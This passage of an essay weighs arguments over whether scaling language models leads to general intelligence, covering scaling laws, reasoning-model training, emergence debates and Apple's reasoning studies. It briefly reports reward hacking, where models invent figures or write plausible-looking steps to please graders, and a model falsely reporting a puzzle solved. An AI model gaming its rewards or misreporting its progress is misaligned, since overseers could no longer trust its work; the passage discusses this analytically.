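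Language models have weakened this part of the case considerably. They have no bodies, and nobody built an infant's knowledge into them, yet they answer most everyday questions sensibly, though not all. Cade Metz, in a New York Times article reposted in *NY Times on AI* (Omelanuk, 2026), describes a test by Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. Weeraman told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. One trick question can't show how common such mistakes are, but the chatbots missed the purpose of the trip, which is the kind of failure Dreyfus and Dreyfus had in mind. Even so, the models seem to have a good deal of common sense, despite the gaps. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a system must have the whole background before it can have any of it.

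### Replies to the argument

Within days of Mitchell's paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to it in a comment on a forum post that summarised it, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* by Eevee🔹 (2021). Ngo agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little data. But he thought GPT-3's few-shot learning made it misguided to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence.

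Few-shot learning means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. If a user types three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model can supply the French. Given three film reviews labelled "good" or "bad", the same model can label a fourth. Its weights don't change in either case, whereas AlphaGo could not have taken up a new task without retraining. If AGI is defined mainly by the ability to learn new skills, few-shot learning is an early and limited form of that ability, so the comparison with the monkey fits GPT-3 badly. Later models that learn unfamiliar games make Ngo's case stronger than it was in 2021.

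Ngo also used Mitchell's second fallacy to support the opposite view, suggesting that if chess and Go proved easier for machines than people expected, mathematics and physics might too. Bill Benzon objected in the same thread that chess and Go are finite games, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. Ngo's suggestion has held up well for mathematics, given how language models now perform on FrontierMath. Luke Muehlhauser complained that Mitchell and Marcus gave no quantified predictions, so he couldn't tell whether they expected slower progress than people who had given them.

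*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* (2021) accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but points out that even narrow work can carry over to other tasks. For example, DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, which also played Atari video games. The review then guesses that chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, which puts GPT-3 closer to 100% than to chess in orders of magnitude. This argument is weaker because the percentages are invented, and because placing chess, GPT-3 and people on one scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell questions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes how common that assumption is, and notes that even talk of intelligence growing exponentially requires a single scale. Without one, nobody can say what fraction of the way to AGI a model has come, though it is still possible to list what the model can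 do.

The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that generality has already arrived because language models, unlike AlexNet or AlphaGo, are not confined to one purpose. But this breadth does not show that they meet any of the stricter definitions of AGI.

Other defenders point to technologies that advanced by increments. The Wright brothers flew gliders for several years before they added an engine in 1903, and their longest flight that year lasted less than a minute. Dreyfus recounts that the first practical digital computer, in 1944, ran on about 3,000 telephone relays, and that the next generation used vacuum tubes as switches but kept the same principle. These cases show that an early success is sometimes a first step toward the larger goal. But we choose them knowing how they turned out, and someone could equally well choose an early success that did not lead to the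 larger goal, such as the mechanical dictionary.

These analogies are more useful for suggesting how to tell the two kinds of case apart. The Wrights reused what they had learned about wings and steering, while rocket engineers reused nothing from climbing trees. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong that replaces the tree with Mount Everest, adds that work on a neighbouring problem can help indirectly by revealing the parts of the real one.

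One way to test this is to see whether gains in one field bring gains in others. Developers could train a model further on mathematics alone, then check whether it also got better at, say, finding mistakes in contracts. If it did, the training would have taught it something that both tasks use. If it improved only at mathematics, the monkey would be a fair comparison, at least for that kind of training. Comparing successive commercial models is less informative. Their scores in different fields tend to rise together, but developers usually train them for many fields at once.

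### Mitchell's view in 2025 and 2026

Mitchell remains sceptical, and in September 2025 she criticised the columnist Thomas Friedman for warning of an approaching superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she said training data could explain his examples, such as an AI "teaching itself" a new language. The next month, in her newsletter *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, she argued that tests of abstract reasoning should measure more than accuracy.

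Mitchell's June 2026 essay in The Yale Review concedes more than the 2021 paper did. She credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She accepts that text captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds, and that AI can replace human intelligence in some domains. Her main complaint is now that AI's abilities are uneven. She argues that a person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, but that an AI system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

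Unevenness is a good reason not to infer one ability from another, so it supports the weak form of the argument. It gives less support to the strong form, because a model could improve at everything and still be better at some things than others.

Mitchell also argues that training on language alone won't be enough. She contrasts people, who have bodies, care about what happens to them and actively look for information, with language models, which she describes as passive predictors of the next word. That description fits pretraining much better than it fits what the newest systems do. Three months after the essay appeared, GPT-6 Astra was working out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games by trying actions and observing the results. But it had no body, and its success in those games doesn't show whether a system needs one to cope with the physical world.

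## The case that scaling leads to general ability

People who expect incremental progress to reach AGI need a reason to think current methods won't stall as the mechanical dictionary did. Their best-known argument is that most lasting progress in the history of AI has come from simple, general methods that improve as computers get faster, while building in human knowledge has helped only for a while.

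### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. A team has a roughly fixed amount of computation during a research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge about the problem. A few years later far more computation is available, and a program that can use it overtakes the one that relies on human knowledge.

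Sutton gives four examples. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers used to write routines for finding edges and cylinders, but networks that learn their own features do much better.

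Sutton's view conflicts with Marcus's plan to build in symbols and with Mitchell's 2021 view that machines would need an infant's basic knowledge. Sutton says researchers should not build in simple ways of thinking about objects and space, because the world is too complicated for such simple ideas. Both sides can cite AlphaGo as support. Marcus calls it a hybrid because of its search procedure, while Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

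Sutton's essay offers only limited support for the claim that scaling leads to AGI, because he chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, and a method can beat its rivals at chess and speech recognition without reaching general intelligence. But the property he identified, whether a method keeps improving as it gets more computation, can be measured. A year later, researchers at OpenAI measured it for language models.

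### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The training texts ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. They measured each network's loss, the average penalty −ln *p* per token, on text the network had not seen.

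With plenty of data and computation, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Doubling would therefore lower a loss of 4 by 0.2, but a loss of 2 by only 0.1. Similar rules held for data and computation, in some cases over a more than ten-million-fold range. The network's design mattered much less, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The gains also carried over from the web pages the networks had trained on to books and Wikipedia articles, where the loss was somewhat higher but fell at about the same rate.

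Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the computation to make their model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and text should instead grow equally. For the same tenfold increase in computation, each should be about 3.2 times larger.

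"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its conclusion by comparing two models trained with the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it got 67.5% right, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

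The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues measured loss. Training programs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and recorded some losses midway, before the adjustments had shrunk, which made training on less text look worse than it was. The regular pattern they found was real, but for two years developers followed the advice and built models that were too large for their data.

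### A worked prediction

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

- *L* is the predicted loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Nobody can predict every next word, because a writer could often have chosen several.
- *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from having a finite model.
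- *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss that comes from training it on a finite amount of text.
- *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants, which the researchers chose, along with *E*, to fit their results.

The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the sum goes as follows:

1. The model term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.083.
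2. The data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.163.
3. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss is 1.81. This halves the distance to *E* but takes about 100 times as much computation, because training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically assigns a probability of about 14% to the actual next token. A loss of 1.81 raises that to 16%, and no model could get above 18%.

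These constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of points in a published graph and refitted the formula. They got *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The table compares the predicted losses.

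| Constants | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The new constants reduce the predicted gain from 0.12 to about 0.09, but they support the main advice better. They imply that a model like Chinchilla should get about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues gave it, whereas the old constants implied about 70. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than this, because it is cheaper to run once people start using it.

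*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as a model's computation rises further above that of the models used to fit the constants. This is a problem for extending the curve to AGI, which would presumably lie well beyond the measured range.

### From fewer errors to new abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave a gap in the argument, because the loss is an average over all tokens, while AGI is defined by what a system can do. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average loss falls by only about 0.002. A model could therefore learn arithmetic with almost no change in its loss.

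Defenders of scaling can reply that useful abilities did arrive as the loss fell. Their main early example was few-shot learning in GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 and smaller versions of it with no worked examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy without examples rose steadily as the models got larger. Accuracy with examples rose faster, so the larger models were also better at learning from the prompt.

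Scaling improved GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, as well as its knowledge. Nobody had designed its training to teach this ability separately. But examples did not always help much. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. It still did poorly on some other tasks, and it did not retain what it had learned from a prompt after that prompt ended.

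### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Developers could forecast a model's abilities if they improved as smoothly as its loss does. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do not. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a typical test of an emergent ability, models below a certain size do no better than guessing, while larger models do much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute over emergence, refers readers to Wei and colleagues' list of 137 such abilities.

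If emergence is real, defenders of scaling could argue that failures in today's models are weak evidence about larger ones, but critics could reply that nobody can then promise that a missing ability will appear.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a paper in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right about 0.1% of the time. Raising its accuracy per digit to 70% brings the score to 2.8%, and raising it to 90% brings the score to 35%. The model's skill improved steadily, but a graph of its scores would stay near zero and then jump. Marking each digit separately would remove the jump.

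This explains many cases but apparently not all. The survey notes that some tasks, including French–English translation and a form of arithmetic, still showed a sharp jump when partial credit was given. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this more directly, on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. It measures both the number of right answers and the probability that each model gave to the right option, which can rise gradually. Both measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, though only in small models.

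A threshold in the loss would be useful for forecasting if people knew where it was, but researchers find such a threshold only after some model has crossed it. Even a known threshold could leave the forecast uncertain. If an ability appeared once the loss fell below 1.85, the larger model in the table would have it by the 2022 constants but not by the 2024 constants. Smooth scoring doesn't solve this either, because people usually need the whole number to be right, and a model that gets 90% of the digits right is still unreliable at arithmetic.

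### How developers train models to reason

The scaling laws concern pretraining. In 2024 developers began to scale up something else, the computation that goes into teaching a model to work through problems and the computation it uses on each question. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model of this kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek then published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The main stage works like this:

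1. The developers take a pretrained model and a large set of problems with known answers.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. It has to put its working between two markers and then give a final answer in a fixed form, for example inside a box.
3. A simple program checks each final answer. For a programming problem, it can run the code. A right answer earns a reward, and so does the correct layout. Nobody marks the working.
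4. The training program compares the attempts. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less so.
5. It repeats this with more problems.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24, all with the correct layout, and two of them reach the right answer, 408. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. DeepSeek's procedure divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to repeat what it did in the two successful attempts, such as splitting 24 into 20 and 4.

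If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing about how to get the answer right. So the pretrained model must sometimes succeed before this training can improve it. This is one reason the second kind of scaling adds to the first instead of replacing it.

DeepSeek's initial version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any worked solutions. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that its answers grew longer during training and that it learned to reconsider its approach partway through. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. To train R1, DeepSeek began with some worked examples, added a reward for keeping to one language, and finished with another round of training based on human preferences.

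A model uses more computation on a question when it writes out more reasoning before answering. It performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it writes, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. If it has to answer immediately, it uses about the same computation per token on a hard question as on an easy one. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a ten-token answer, it uses about a thousand times as much computation as it would by answering immediately. Developers can therefore often get better answers from the same trained model by letting it write for longer.

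This training method answers part of the criticism of language models. It rewards right answers, whereas pretraining favours likely text. It also weakens LeCun's argument that errors multiply as a model writes. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong and no error gets fixed, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time. A model that fixes nine errors in ten gets it right about 90% of the time. DeepSeek achieved its gains without the explicit variables that Marcus considers necessary, and used explicit rules only to check the results.

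### How much computation this now takes

Developers rarely publish how they divide computation between training stages, but Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has done so for one model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed spending more computation on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. The article says the same is true at the leading laboratories generally, but one company's disclosure doesn't establish that.

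SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. It attributes all the gains in OpenAI's models over 18 months to training after pretraining. If this is right, it is better evidence for the second kind of scaling than most comparisons between models, because the pretraining stayed the same. It would also mean that the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws don't directly describe the improvement in those models.

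Counting operations understates how much reinforcement learning costs compared with pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed. It assumes only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends so much of the time writing out attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

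The returns are also uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a developer would need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more computation at answer time. But computation at answer time adds to the cost of every question, whereas one training run can serve millions of users. Epoch AI replies that data on how reinforcement learning scales is scarce, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

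### The need for answers that can be checked

DeepSeek's method depends on a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Such programs can be written for many tasks in mathematics, programming and games, but no simple program can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a business plan is wise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that rewarding only the outcome may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

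A developer could instead train a second network to grade the answers. DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit such graders, a problem known as reward hacking. If a grader tends to give higher marks to business plans with many figures, the model can raise its score by inventing figures. Grading each step of a model's reasoning has a similar risk, since the model can learn to write steps that merely look correct.

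Checking only the final answer can reward a bad method. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right, and would earn the full reward. The same trick turns 15/35 into 1/3, which is wrong, so training on many varied problems should discourage it, though it could survive training on a narrow set.

Rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weaker evidence about other tasks than it may seem. Stanford HAI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Programmers can write tests to show whether a repair works. The case for general ability depends on either good ways to check much more of what people do, or skills that spread from tasks with checks to tasks without them. Experiments on mathematics and ordinary work could test whether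 skills spread this way.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people cite Sutton's essay in support of language models, but he doubts that they are a route to general intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen when it acts. He said an agent also needs a goal, because without one no action is better than another.

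Patel objected that reasoning models do have a goal when they try to solve a mathematics problem. Sutton accepted that mathematics was different, since a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions, but he said that "the empirical world has to be learned". The dispute is therefore narrower than his remarks about goals suggest, and is mostly about whether training with rewards can extend to situations where a system must find out what its actions do.

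Sutton also thinks language models only partly follow his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on text that people wrote, and the supply of text is finite. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as saying "we just have to see" whether another approach will eventually supersede them. He does not object to sophisticated design, provided it improves with more computation.

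Developers can make up for a shortage of human text by generating practice problems or simulated worlds. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this approach "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. Robotics results give his view some support. In Stanford HAI's figures, which run to about March 2026, robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in one simulated benchmark but only 12% of real household tasks. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of simulation alone. The objection applies much less to mathematics, because an automatically generated problem can be as real as any other.

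His most persistent complaint is that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. An assistant can keep notes about a user, but the network does not learn from their conversations. Javed, Sutton's former student, acknowledges that Cursor updates its autocomplete model using data from many users, but objects that this does not let one person teach their own copy something specific. Updating a network after each new example tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

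Sutton believes that the right algorithm can solve this problem, partly by letting some weights change quickly and others hardly at all. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Sutton had left the company Keen to build systems that learn in real time. He and Javed call their new company Oak Lab. In May, however, Sutton had told an MIT audience that he could not yet show large-scale examples of the design, mainly because reliable continual learning did not exist.

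## Reasoning tests that models failed, and what the failures showed

Reasoning models have made much of their progress on problems with checkable answers, so critics have looked for checkable problems that the models still get wrong. The two best-known studies came from Apple. In 2024 its researchers changed the details of school mathematics questions, and in 2025 they made simple puzzles longer until the models failed.

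### School questions with the details changed

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The questions are public, so a model's training data may include them. To test whether this mattered, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the originals.

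They tested 25 models: 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight worked examples. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
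| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the test questions lowered most models' scores by a few points, with the numbers having a larger effect than the names. GPT-4o's score barely changed.

The extra conditions made the questions harder. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, which comes to $31. The first extra condition cuts the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, for a total of $24. The second takes 25% off bills above $10, which leaves $18. Small models did far worse on these questions, but o1-preview did about as well as before.

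The largest drops in accuracy came from adding sentences that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and the open model Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Giving a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant sentence usually didn't help, although a few of the weaker models improved a lot.

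Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi error fits that explanation, because many school questions end in a subtraction. But school questions rarely include useless numbers, so a pupil might also subtract the small kiwis, and the researchers didn't compare the models with pupils. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. In one about how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, the models calculated the difference for the food that was left. A question about inflation is better evidence. It included today's prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off today's bill.

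The drops caused by new names and numbers are much weaker evidence. A model that gets 85% of such questions right overall can easily score anywhere from 78% to 92% on a given set of 100. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their drops are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Another model, Phi-2, no longer did significantly worse on the new questions when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, so it probably had trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to do. The retest didn't cover the irrelevant sentences, which caused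 drops far too large to be explained by chance.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 questions in other ways and tested four models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98.0% of the original questions right. On a score that gives more weight to heavily altered questions, it got 96.5% after rewording and 96.6% with irrelevant sentences added. Rewording had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but it fell from 89.3% to 68.3% with irrelevant sentences. These sentences were not the ones Apple used, so o4-mini might still fail on Apple's. Even so, the results suggest that rewording and irrelevant sentences affect better models much less.

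Golsefid also found that all four models often failed to object when a question was altered to include an impossible premise. Such a question might ask how many apples remain after someone eats nine from a basket of six. Three of the models, including o4-mini, objected only 7–8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. Phi4-mini, the weakest on the original questions, objected most often, at 47%. The prompt told the models to return a number, which may have discouraged them from objecting. But they had the same instruction when a question left out essential information, and they objected to those questions more than 90% of the time.

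### Puzzles of increasing length

The second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), came from much of the same Apple team and used four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

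The shortest solution for *n* disks has three parts:

1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other *n* − 1 disks on top of it.

Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and *n* take 2^*n* − 1, so ten disks take 1,023.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks such reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, most with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move.

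On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was almost perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers, they failed on a version that needs only 24 moves.

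More surprisingly, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although most were well below their length limit. They also failed at about the same size on the Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt gave the complete procedure and they only had to follow it, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

If these errors were like human slips in mental arithmetic, having room to write out the steps should have prevented most of them. But people also make mistakes when copying out hundreds of similar steps, and the study had no human scores for comparison.

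### Objections and replications

Critics of language models took the study as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argues that the failures came mainly from the design of the tests. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One of Lawsen's objections, that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, is plainly right. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which Apple had tested, so the models would have scored zero on those cases however well they reasoned. Apple left these cases out of its revised paper and replied that most models already failed with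 three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of an answer. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token answer can hold about 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks but not 13, and Apple's revised paper omits puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, because 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens. In the first version of his rebuttal, Lawsen blamed the limit for these failures too, because he assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, but readers pointed out that they don't.

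The corrected rebuttal suggests instead that models stop before they have to, and quotes one model's output: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but Apple's checker also found wrong moves early in the lists. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

Lawsen's third main objection is that the models could give the solution as a program. When asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 wrote one with "very high accuracy". Lawsen gives no figures and admits to running too few trials for a reliable result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for this puzzle are so common that they were probably in the models' training data. That is a good reason not to treat the program as evidence of reasoning, but it doesn't justify discounting programs when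 judging progress towards AGI, since most people who had to list 32,767 moves would want to use a computer.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and began each request from the position the model had reached, which made answer length much less of an obstacle. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two models working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving back and forth without making progress.

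The results were very different for the river-crossing puzzle, where Gemini took 100 pairs across in a boat for four without difficulty. One pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, so the solution repeats the same round trip and takes 197 crossings. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few moves are safe. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used when most of the models it tested failed with three pairs.

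Both sides were therefore partly right. Apple's river-crossing results provide little evidence about reasoning models in general, but the failures at eight disks were real, and neither the length limit nor the impossible puzzles explain them.

### Whether errors multiply

The long puzzles are a good test of LeCun's argument that language models' errors compound. If a model has a probability *e* of making a mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a flawless ten-disk solution is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%. The table gives the chance for other sizes and levels of accuracy.

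| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. A model has an even chance of completing about 0.69/*e* steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The feasible task becomes ten times longer, although the score on a single-step benchmark would rise by less than one percentage point.

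In practice, a model's mistakes are not independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but writing out their reasoning reduced it. The formula can therefore be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate either. With ten disks, Claude typically made its first mistake within about 100 moves, which suggests an accuracy of roughly 99% per move. At that rate it should have solved the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, but it almost always succeeded. With twelve disks, it went wrong before move 50. Claude's accuracy on each move evidently depended on the size of the puzzle.

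Random sampling of tokens explains less of the failure than one might expect. One unlucky token can make a sound solution wrong, so Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It then solved none of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, compared with 18.2% under random sampling.

Models sometimes leave their mistakes uncorrected, as the formula assumes. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, continued, and reported at step 63 that all the disks were in place, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

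But a program can catch a model's mistakes. Suppose it asks the model for each move five times and takes the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million moves, so a million moves will have about a 99% chance of being flawless. Voting won't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. *LEAD* (2026) describes limiting the influence of earlier mistakes by giving the model only the current position, asking for one move and discarding the rest of the text.

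*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without an error. This is strong evidence against the view that compounding errors must ruin any long task done by language models. A critic can fairly reply that the system around the model deserves part of the credit, and that few jobs divide as neatly into small steps that are easy to check.

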